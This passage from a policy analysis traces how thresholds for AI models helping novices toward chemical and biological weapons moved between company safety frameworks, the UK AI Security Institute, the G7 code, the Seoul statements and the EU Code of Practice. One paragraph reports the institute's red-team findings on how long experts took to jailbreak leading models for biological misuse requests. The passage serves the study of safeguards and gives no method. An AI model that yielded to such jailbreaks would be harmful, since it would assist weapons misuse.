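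The trial's size also limits what it can show. Suppose that half the participants had a model, and that 5 percent of people complete the tasks without one, or about four in a group of 76. If a model doubled that to eight, a trial of this size would usually find no significant difference. If it multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, about 15 would succeed, and the trial would probably detect the difference. On these hypothetical numbers, the result is good evidence that the effect on laboratory work was smaller than the effect on protocols, but poor evidence that there was no effect on laboratory work.

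The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two for companies' thresholds, because those thresholds concern people who can create or develop a threat, and a written plan achieves neither. But the trial used mid-2025 models, and models have improved a great deal since. Officials also cautioned in the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute's own results came from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

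In 2026 the institute published a lot of work on what AI systems can do when the user's skill hardly matters. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. In October it published a study of whether coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can do the whole job, measuring how much it improves a novice's performance is less useful for judging the danger.

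### The request before Bletchley

Britain's first chance to influence companies came before the institute existed. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit. According to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), formal talks with companies and other countries began early that month.

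The policies came out on 27 October, together with the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that companies might adopt. The UK Government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's page collecting the policies adds a seventh, Inflection.

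Officials had asked the companies to cover nine areas. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which risks it will monitor and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. This amounts to a safety framework, so the request encouraged companies to have one.

The government can't take much credit for Anthropic's policy, which came out on 19 September, at most a few weeks after the talks began. Anthropic attributed the idea to ARC Evals, and the government acknowledged in the press notice that several companies were already putting such policies into practice.

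OpenAI is a better candidate for British influence. It promised a framework on 26 October, one day before the companies published their policies, and the British deadline explains that timing better than the executive order does. At the summit, the roundtable that Donelan chaired concluded that companies needed to improve their policies and put them in place "in months, not years". OpenAI published its framework in December. The company may well have been working on it already, but the British had given it a date to work towards and an audience for the result.

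In *AI safety policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared what the companies had published with the 42 practices they counted in the government's list, and found that the leading companies were not meeting them.

The request therefore affected whether frameworks existed, or at least how soon they appeared. It also encouraged testing in a general way, because model evaluation was one of the nine areas. None of the nine descriptions mentions a user's skill, so it is hard to see how the request could have led to a novice tier.

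### What companies could take from the list of practices

Officials called the list a point of reference, not government policy. They suggested that companies define risk thresholds by dangerous capabilities and make them testable enough that different observers with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one. Their example, a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, involved neither weapons nor novices.

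The British advice about testability may still have influenced the novice tier, since OpenAI and Anthropic both described their novices by education, which observers can check. But neither company credited the advice, and the need to recruit trial participants would explain this choice equally well.

The UK suggested that companies inform the relevant government authorities when a model crosses a threshold. In October 2024, a year after that suggestion was published, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protections. This promise is closer to the UK suggestion than to the executive order's reporting duty.

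The passage on weapons, by contrast, seems to be adapted from the White House commitments of July 2023. British officials advised companies to test for help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". The White House commitments list the same four activities in the same order and the same three kinds of weapon, and they also leave out nuclear weapons. The officials knew of the commitments, since they wrote that many leading companies had committed to six of the nine areas in July. They dropped the phrase about barriers to entry and referred only to "users". Neither version specified a level of skill that a company could have copied.

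Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024, which cited a UK government paper and borrowed the term "responsible capability scaling", is the clearest case of a company taking something from the British government. But the term evidently derives from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published five weeks before the British list. Officials openly said they had gathered ideas from companies and researchers, and they gave this one, which Anthropic and ARC Evals had developed, a slightly different name. The British list probably helped shape the form of Google DeepMind's framework and made the approach easier to adopt, since a company may rather follow a government than a competitor. The word "non-expert" more likely came from inside Google DeepMind.

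### Testing models before release

At Bletchley, governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK Government's *AISS statement on safety testing* describes a growing role for governments in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models. By May 2024, when AISI published its *Fourth progress report*, the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

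This left very little time to influence OpenAI's framework of December 2023. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their novice tiers later, so the institute's staff could have discussed attackers' skill with them first. But the biology results the institute published in May 2024 compared models with people at PhD level, so the institute is an unlikely source for a threshold about amateurs or science graduates.

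Some evidence suggests that the companies also influenced the institute. In the Trends Report, the institute wrote that its chemistry and biology work includes assessing models "relative to labs' own risk thresholds". The company decides what help, given to whom, counts as dangerous, and the institute checks whether a model provides it. Testing against companies' novice tiers will require novices, or a realistic substitute for them, however the institute would have worded those tiers itself.

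Influence on the companies' tests is more plausible, but hard to trace. The institute gives companies feedback and has hundreds of questions and other tests that they could learn from. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to them, and it leaves decisions about release to the companies. An outsider who notices that a company has changed its biology tests cannot tell whether the institute suggested the change.

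The effect on safeguards is easier to see. The institute tests models for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests for one leading model. Finding one for another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer. It attributed the progress to extra layers of protection companies had added and to their greater effort to find and fix such weaknesses, work the institute helps with. These are only two examples, and the institute still found jailbreaks in every system it tested.

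The institute also helped spread safety frameworks more directly. In September 2024, after companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish frameworks, it invited companies and researchers to a closed conference meant to speed up their design and implementation. A novice tier could have come up in those discussions, but OpenAI had already introduced one nine months before the invitation.

### People who changed sides

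The institute hired from the companies whose models it tests. In February 2024 it announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and its research agenda mentions technical experts from top industry labs. Geoffrey Irving, one of its research directors, came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring.

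Leung co-authored both the May 2023 paper on extreme risks and the July white paper with the non-expert example, so the institute had someone on its staff from the start who knew the argument about non-experts at first hand. Even so, the institute did not immediately adopt the white paper's term in its statements of purpose. Its founding document mentions a "human attacker", and its first plan for evaluations mentions "bad actors".

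These moves were from companies into government, so they could explain how a developer's or a researcher's idea of the novice reached the institute, but not how an idea from the institute reached a developer's framework.

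## From the G7 code to the EU Code of Practice, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed the executive order, the G7 countries announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The code's passage on weapons came from the White House commitments of July. EU legislators copied the passage into a recital of the AI Act, and the experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice reworked it in 2025. All four versions of the passage include the phrase "barriers to entry", but none mentions the skill of the people a model might help.

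The EU code requires the companies that sign it to set thresholds for weapons, but lets them decide whether a threshold mentions novices.

### A missing comma

In July the White House had promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 had already begun talks on AI in May, which led to the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Much of it repeats the July commitments. The item on cyberattacks has the same caveat about defensive uses, nearly word for word, and developers again promise a "robust insider threat detection program".

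The G7 added nuclear weapons to the three types in the July text. It also made two changes to the rest of the sentence, one deliberate and one apparently accidental.

| Text | Wording on barriers | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "Lower barriers to entry for" | "Development, design, acquisition, or use" |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "Lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for" | "Development, design acquisition, or use" |
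| AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | "Barriers to entry can be lowered, including for" | "Development, design acquisition, or use" |

The G7 code is missing a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The official G7 version on the Japanese foreign ministry's website and a copy on an Italian banking-law site both omit it, though they differ in small ways, such as whether "risk-based" has a hyphen. The error was therefore probably in the document itself, not a website's typing error.

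The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page has the same slip, in a list of risks that it credits to "international approaches". The credit alone could refer to several documents. The comma narrows it down. Suppose that a published list loses a particular comma once in 500 times, and that someone who copies a list with the slip leaves it uncorrected half the time. The shared slip is then

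(1 ÷ 2) ÷ (1 ÷ 500) = 250

times as likely if the EU text descends from the G7's as it would be if the two were unrelated. These rates are guesses, but even if the answer is ten times too high, the comma is much better evidence of copying than publication dates usually are.

The word "including" is also out of place in the recital's warning that barriers can be lowered, "including for weapons development", because weapons are the item's only subject. The word is left over from the G7 code, which has "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". Removing "non-state actors, for" gives the recital's wording.

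Copyists often make this kind of cut by accident, when the eye jumps from one "for" to the next. The EU's drafters may also have removed the mention of non-state actors deliberately. They rephrased other items on the list, and they dropped a "which" from the one on cyberattacks, leaving it ungrammatical. Possibly nobody decided that the recital should leave out who receives the help, so it would be unwise to read a policy into the omission.

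The list's last item, a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", appears in the G7 code and the recital but not in the White House text. "Domain activity" is not normal English and may be a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*. The EU takes part in the G7, so a European delegation could have proposed this item. The EU would then have reused its own wording in the recital, although the weapons item originated in the White House text.

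The European Commission put the G7 code on its website the day it was announced (*Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The EU therefore had the complete text before the AI Act was final, though legislators may equally have worked from a late draft.

### Why non-state actors and not non-experts

The executive order used both "non-experts" and "non-state actors", but the G7 code, published the same day, used only "non-state actors". Both documents add that term to July's phrase about barriers, so American officials may have carried it from one to the other.

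"Non-state actors" is also the obvious term for diplomats. Arms control treaties bind states, and governments have long worried separately about everyone else. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states not to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That tradition does not distinguish between experts and non-experts.

The G7 code's passage is much broader than a novice threshold. It mentions non-state actors, who may be experts or beginners, only as an example, and the word "including" leaves room for states. The passage is also less demanding, because organisations that follow the code agree only to "devote attention" to the listed risks when they test their systems, and only "as appropriate".

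### Two documents from Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised in a joint document to publish safety frameworks. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. Their next sentence refers to Resolution 1540, which also covers means of delivery, so the resolution is a likelier source for this passage than any company's framework. The ministers may have taken "meaningfully" from the AI debate, since OpenAI's definition of its High level used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" and the British institute's founding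 document used "meaningfully lower barriers".

Five months later Anthropic announced a threshold for models that could "meaningfully assist someone with a basic technical background". The ministers' statement also used the words "meaningfully assist", but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because the words are ordinary and the policy itself uses "significantly" instead. If Anthropic did have the statement in mind, it replaced the group the ministers had named with one defined by education.

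British officials chose quite loosely among terms for the people AI might help to cause harm. The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, refers to "malicious actors" in its summary but quotes the statement's "non-state actors" in its notes. The government's release about the companies' promises uses "bad actors". These terms are not equivalent, because "malicious actors" can include a state weapons laboratory and exclude a hobbyist who is merely reckless. Given this loose usage, the choice of term may not be a reliable sign that one text influenced another.

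The companies' document does not describe an attacker, and it lets the companies set the thresholds, with input from their home governments where appropriate. The UK and Republic of Korea governments defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Only one of the sixteen companies, the French company Mistral AI, was based in the EU. The commitments gave European governments no particular claim to be consulted on the wording of American companies' thresholds.

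The companies also promised to align their thresholds with international agreements their home governments had joined. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban these weapons regardless of who makes them, so the promise gave companies a reason to cover such weapons but not to single out non-experts.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would work together on where risks became severe. The ministers planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The declaration from that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds, so the only thresholds were the companies' own.

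The companies' commitments produced frameworks. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements* (2025) mentions IBM and Samsung among companies that published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments.

### What the drafts contained

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It required a code of practice explaining how developers of the most capable general-purpose models could meet their duties. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups began work on the code in October and published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) on 14 November.

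The draft's entry on weapons covers "dual-use science risks" that enable CBRN attacks through "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use". These are the four stages from the White House text, in the same order, but the entry no longer mentions barriers to entry. It also doesn't specify who receives help, so it would apply equally to a model that helped a professor and one that helped a student.

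Elsewhere the draft classifies the actors behind a risk by how they are organised, as states, groups, individuals or autonomous AI agents. Another passage refers to the "number, capacity, and willingness" of bad actors. Capacity would include skill, along with money and equipment, and is the closest the draft comes to the idea of a novice.

The chairs acknowledged their sources more openly than most drafters of such texts, listing existing best practices, nearly 430 submissions, a workshop with developers, the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley declaration. The draft's rule on thresholds borrowed from the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies had voluntarily agreed to identify risks that would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Within six months, the European draft required a tier at which risk would be "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

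The chairs had not decided what the tiers should contain and were looking to developers for wording. Under the rule, they asked readers, "Is there already a nascent standard or a consensus forming?" OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published novice tiers by then, so the answer could have been yes, at least for biological weapons.

The chairs published two more drafts, in December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced the December draft, which the chairs described as a set of compromises between developers, civil society and others. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that many changes were still to come. They took comments on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March 2025 and finished the code in July, about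 two months after the date the first draft had set for the final version.

The words "novice" and "non-expert" do not appear in the November draft, or in the final code's list of risks, its rules on tiers and testing, or its glossary. If either word was added in December or March, the chairs had removed it from those parts by July.

### The final entry

Nine of the thirteen experts wrote the safety chapter of the EU code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every company that signs it to assess four risks, the first of which is CBRN. The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents". It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and also cases where a model greatly raises the impact that somebody could achieve with weapons or related materials. The stages it lists are "design, development, acquisition, release,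 distribution, and use".

| Text | Who receives the help | How much help | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Not specified | "Lower barriers to entry" | Biological, chemical, radiological |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "Non-state actors", among others | "Lower barriers to entry" | CBRN |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Non-state actors" | "Meaningfully assist" | Chemical, biological |
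| Recital 110, 2024 | Not specified | Barriers "can be lowered" | CBRN |
| First EU draft, November 2024 | Not specified | "Enabling" attacks | CBRN |
| Final EU code, July 2025 | "Malicious actors" | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | CBRN |

The chairs restored the reference to barriers and, for the first time in this line of texts, added an adverb, "significantly". Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds already used the word, but it is too common to show where the chairs got it. The chairs also put "design" before "development" and added release and distribution. A connection with the White House commitments of 2023 would be difficult to prove from the final wording alone, but the texts in between make it clear.

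The phrase "malicious actors" includes trained attackers, whom a novice tier leaves out. On its own it would exclude careless amateurs, but the entry also covers accidents. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so companies must consider malicious actors, but the risk is not limited to them.

The words about impact move the entry further from a novice threshold. A rough way to think about the danger is

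expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

A novice tier mainly captures increases in the middle term, the chance of success, among a large group of people whose chance was close to zero. Suppose instead that ten hostile experts each have a 10 percent chance of success, and that a model makes a successful attack ten times as harmful without changing that chance. The expected harm rises tenfold, although no novice can do anything new. The EU code covers this case, unlike a framework with only a novice tier.

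So a signatory that cites its novice tier must also explain why helping people who are already trained leaves the risk acceptable. OpenAI had such an argument in 2023 for rating meaningful help to experts as Medium. The EU code requires signatories to include this argument in what they submit to the regulator, the Commission's AI Office.

### Skill appears in other parts of the code

The chairs did grade people by ability in the code's security requirements. Signatories must protect their models from theft by outsiders, whom the glossary describes as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months. These attackers have a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The description probably comes from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades attackers in nearly the same way and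 which the code cites as security guidance.

The code is almost as specific about the people who test models. They can qualify with a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years of directly relevant work.

The code does not describe the attacker's skill for CBRN weapons, although companies had published several descriptions that the chairs could have adapted. It does not explain the omission. The chairs may have thought that a fixed definition would become outdated or that companies disagreed too much, or they may have wanted a broader entry. Their description of an attacker's skill elsewhere shows only that they knew how to write one.

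A company could still include a novice in its assessment. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how harm could occur, and its model testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the "misuse actors" in those scenarios. This requirement is easy to meet if the scenario involves an untrained person, but testers must use state-of-the-art techniques in every case, so a company could not use such a scenario to justify weak testing. The code suggests human uplift studies as one method but sets no rule on whom to recruit.

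### Tiers that companies define

Signatories must set "systemic risk tiers" for CBRN. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A company may choose a different kind of criterion for some other risks, but not for CBRN or the other three risks on the main list. The company must define the tiers "in terms of model capabilities", make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

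Some of the frameworks described earlier would not easily meet these conditions. Cohere's has no weapons category, so the company would need to write one if it signed and its models fell under these rules. xAI's threshold, the share of restricted questions a model answers, is easy to measure, but it seems to track whether the model refuses, and a model that refuses may still be capable. Microsoft puts help to low-skilled people at its highest level, so once a model reached that level, the company would need to define a higher one.

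Because tiers must be measurable, a signatory that wants a novice tier has another reason to define novices by their education. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done so before the EU introduced this requirement.

Companies also decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must justify the decision, leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail, and develop, sell or use a model only if they have found the risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess it again. These requirements are stricter than anything in the G7 code or the Seoul statement. But a company could meet them with a tier for professional biologists, or one for low-resourced groups, if it could defend the choice.

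That defence depends partly on what other companies do. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of such models as the best ones, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. Every signatory's framework has to be state of the art. If most developers have a novice tier, a developer without one would have to persuade the AI Office that its approach is at least as advanced. An industry habit can therefore become something like a legal expectation, although the chairs never wrote it into the Code.

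The entry does not specify a baseline, though other parts of the code compare models with each other. Under some conditions, a company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed or one released before the code. It can skip the security measures entirely if its model is less capable than one anybody can download. These rules reduce work where a new model adds little danger, but they don't measure uplift.

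### Markus Anderljung's part

One of the nine experts was Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the July 2023 white paper whose list of dangerous abilities includes helping a non-expert. He and Yoshua Bengio, another of the nine, had also helped write the May 2023 paper on extreme risks. At least one person who wrote the EU code therefore knew the non-expert example well, so unfamiliarity does not explain why the chairs left the word out.

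Anderljung's presence shows little else about the wording. He was a vice-chair of the working group on governance, and the CBRN entry most likely began in a different group, led by Matthias Samwald, which dealt with identifying risks. All nine put their names to the finished chapter, so their names don't show who proposed or objected to a phrase. There is also no reason to think Anderljung was attached to "non-expert", which was one of several illustrations in the white paper.

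His ideas are easier to recognise in the EU code's rules on tiers. The code requires tiers based on capabilities and allows companies to add risk estimates, much as he and two co-authors had advised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Several developers were doing something similar by March 2025, so the chairs could have reached the same rule by reading the companies' frameworks.

The EU Code of Practice adopted an approach to thresholds that researchers and companies had developed together. Its phrase about weapons came separately, through the White House and the G7. If a researcher's wording had entered European law through Anderljung, it would appear in the Code, but neither the approach nor the phrase came that way.

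### Signatures and enforcement

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The code cannot have given OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic the idea of a novice tier, because all three had published theirs before the first draft appeared, though Anthropic did so only a month before, when the chairs were already at work. The drafts could have influenced companies that wrote their first framework in 2025. But a company that closely followed the November draft would have included CBRN weapons in its framework without giving novices particular attention.

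The code's effect on a framework is easier to detect in practices that the code requires and that companies seldom adopted for their own reasons. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. They must also record how and why they changed each version of the framework, review it at least every twelve months, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A timeline estimate that first appeared after July 2025 would be a plausible sign of European influence. A changelog would be weaker evidence, since companies might keep one anyway, and a tier for people with basic scientific training would be hardly any evidence.

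The AI Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order. The European rules require developers to reduce the risk, which the order's reporting duty did not.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the AI Act rather than the companies' promises themselves, so it could not penalise a developer merely for having no novice tier. But it could challenge a developer whose tiers ignored an obvious group of attackers, on the ground that the company had not properly assessed the risk.

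That gives the Commission some influence, for the first time, over how companies describe the attacker. Officials might ask a company without a novice tier to add one, as its competitors have, or tell a company with only a novice tier that the code's "malicious actors" include trained people. Risk tiers were also a subject for the code's signatory taskforce in 2026. If the signatories agree on a common CBRN tier, the AI Office will be able to hold them to a single description of the attacker, which they will have helped to write.

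## Developer thresholds after the order was revoked, 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their novice tiers after the revocation, and both still describe the novice as someone with a basic technical education. Google DeepMind had used the same word as the order, "non-expert", but replaced it with "low-resourced actor" fifteen days after the revocation. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, each with a threshold for people of limited skill.

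New government texts gave developers little wording about novices. California's law refers to "expert-level assistance", and a 2026 executive order centres on cyber risk. OpenAI copied the EU Code's entry on weapons into a compliance document but kept its own novice threshold a few pages later.

### Three tiers before and after

Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had novice tiers when the order was revoked in January 2025. The table compares the last version of each framework before the revocation with a recent one.

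| Developer and date | Who receives the help | Which weapons | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Anyone with "basic training in a relevant field" | CBRN | Textbooks and search engines |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Known biological and chemical | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "A non-expert" | Known biological | "Other means" |
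| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | CBRN | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | CBRN | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Chemical and biological | None stated |

The order had listed all four types of weapon. As the weapons column shows, OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed their coverage, while Google DeepMind widened its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made nuclear and radiological threats a "research category", an area the company studies but has no thresholds for. OpenAI planned to consult the US government about them because much of the relevant information is classified.

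Google DeepMind's change of noun, in a version Google dates to 4 February 2025, is harder to interpret. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a company whose tier rested on the order had a 30 percent chance of abandoning the tier after the revocation, and a company with its own reasons for the tier had a 5 percent chance. If the three companies decided independently, the chances are as follows.

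| Outcome | If the tiers rested on the order | If the companies had their own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody abandons the tier | 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 |
| One company abandons it | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² ≈ 0.44 | 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.14 |

If Google DeepMind kept its tier in substance, the result favours independent reasons over the order as the explanation by about two and a half to one, but if it abandoned the tier, the order is favoured by about three to one.

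The change looks more like a redesign than an abandonment. The new term covers a trained biologist with little money, whom the old amateur level left out, so Google DeepMind did not simply loosen its threshold. It also seems to have removed its separate level for experts in the same revision, which suggests it was rethinking the whole passage. Fifteen days is a short time to rewrite and approve a safety framework, and the summit in France a week later is enough to explain the date. Still, staff could have anticipated the revocation after the November election, and the order's word did disappear from the threshold.

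The calculation also overstates how informative the test is. The order never required a company to have a novice tier, so a company could have dropped one without penalty on 19 January, even before the order was revoked. That makes 30 percent look too high. At 10 percent, three retained tiers would favour independent reasons by less than 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

The three newcomers, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are somewhat better evidence because they chose to publish thresholds for people of limited skill after the order was revoked. But they had presumably done much of the drafting in 2024, when the order was still in force and some of them were working under the promise they had made in Seoul.

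### Reasons that outlasted the order

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives a reason for a novice tier that doesn't depend on government policy. The company tracks a risk closely only if it is "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A novice making a known weapon meets this criterion because the threat actor is new, while a state laboratory making the same weapon does not, since states could already do it. A company that adopts this criterion more or less has to base any threshold for known weapons on people who could not make them before, unless the threshold is about scale or cost.

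OpenAI said that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria and that some of its internal reports have a parallel in Anthropic's policy. It also said it consults the US government "and its partners", along with legal and policy mandates, but did not link any of these to the novice threshold.

The revision made novices more central than in 2023. OpenAI cut its four levels to two, High and Critical. It removed the Medium level, which covered help to experts with known threats, and the Critical entry for people with no training. For known weapons, that leaves help to novices at High and, at Critical, a model that can carry out the whole process itself. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

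Test results gave companies another reason to keep the tier, or at least made it awkward to remove, since removing it as models approached it would have looked like changing the standard to suit them. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected successors of its o3 model to reach the High level and was worried about "novice uplift". When OpenAI released an agent that could operate a computer, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*.

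The same results made the tier more burdensome to keep. In 2024 a novice threshold required little of a company, because no model was close to it. By the summer of 2025 it meant adding safeguards to a commercial product, so a company's decision to keep it then is better evidence of its own view of the danger.

European rules can explain the companies' thresholds for only part of the period. All three companies signed the EU Code in the summer of 2025, and it requires measurable tiers for CBRN weapons, though not for novices. The code was not final for the first six months after the revocation. The Seoul commitments applied throughout because they never depended on the American order, but they don't mention weapons.

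Habit probably mattered too, since the companies had built tests around these thresholds. But all three rewrote the surrounding text at least once, and Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold on 31 March 2025, ten weeks after the revocation. According to its version history, the new threshold covers models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Habit does not explain why Anthropic kept the novice threshold as the lowest when it revised the list.

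### Six companies and one phrase

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, published a brief comparing six member companies' biological thresholds. The Forum found "convergence around a 'non-expert uplift' threshold". It summarised this threshold as whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources.

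| Company | Who receives the help | What they can then do | Place in the company's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "A non-subject matter expert" | "Reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | The only one listed |
| Anthropic | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Lower of two |
| Google DeepMind | "A low-resourced actor" | Cause a mass casualty event | The only one listed |
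| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | One of several scenarios |
| Microsoft | "A low-skilled actor" | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Critical, highest of three |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | High, lower of two |

The developers' thresholds agree, but less closely than the Forum's summary suggests. Google DeepMind's entry is about resources, so the Forum had to infer limited expertise. Meta's includes people of moderate skill. Amazon requires that the person can "reliably" produce the weapon, and Meta has a scenario in which the cell can "consistently" carry out laboratory work. A model that let one novice in twenty succeed might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

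The Forum also gave two versions of the threshold. Its summary refers to enabling people to get a weapon. Two pages later, a model meets the threshold if it meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill attackers would need. A model that cut a novice's reading from a year to a month would meet the second version, even if every novice still failed in the laboratory. The Forum cautioned that information alone may not be enough, and recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards.

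OpenAI puts help to novices at High and Microsoft puts it at Critical, mostly because they label skill levels differently. Microsoft's High level includes help to a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education. That is close to Anthropic's novice, and many such people are novices by OpenAI's definition. Microsoft keeps "low-skilled" for people with less education than that, and ranks helping them above helping experts with a novel threat and well above helping experts with a known one.

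The order of Microsoft's levels has a recognisable source.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Experts get meaningful help with a known threat | Experts get "some assistance" with a known threat |
| High | Experts can develop a novel threat, or people with basic training can create a threat | Experts get meaningful help with a novel threat, or medium-skilled people with a known one |
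| Critical | Experts can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone can create a known one | Experts get meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or low-skilled people with a known one |

Microsoft almost certainly worked from OpenAI's beta. Both frameworks have the same three levels with the same names, and both join an expert and a less skilled person with "or" in each of the upper two. Two companies are unlikely to have arrived at all of this separately. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped half of this scheme, so by May 2025 Microsoft's framework kept more of the original scheme than OpenAI's own framework did.

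One phrase in Microsoft's Critical level resembles the order. In the Frontier Model Forum's table, a model is Critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for low-skilled people seeking a known CBRN weapon. The order's phrase was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts. No other developer's threshold resembles the order's wording as closely. But the only distinctive word the two phrases share is "barrier", which was already in the July 2023 commitments that Microsoft had accepted. Microsoft may have had the order in mind, but the wording is not enough to establish that.

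### Whom the Forum credited

The summary sentence in the Forum's brief takes most of its wording from Anthropic's threshold, which concerned models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. The Forum's sentence also has "individuals or groups", followed by the same three verbs in the same order, and none of the other five entries in the brief's table contains "obtain". The Forum seems to have taken Anthropic's text, made the description of the person less specific, and presented the result as what its members had in common.

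In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum reported that it had discussed biosafety thresholds with experts from academia, industry and government. It did not name the officials, their agencies or their countries. Officials therefore had a chance to influence the consensus, but all six companies had already published their thresholds by May 2025. The officials may have influenced the brief's emphasis or its advice about evidence.

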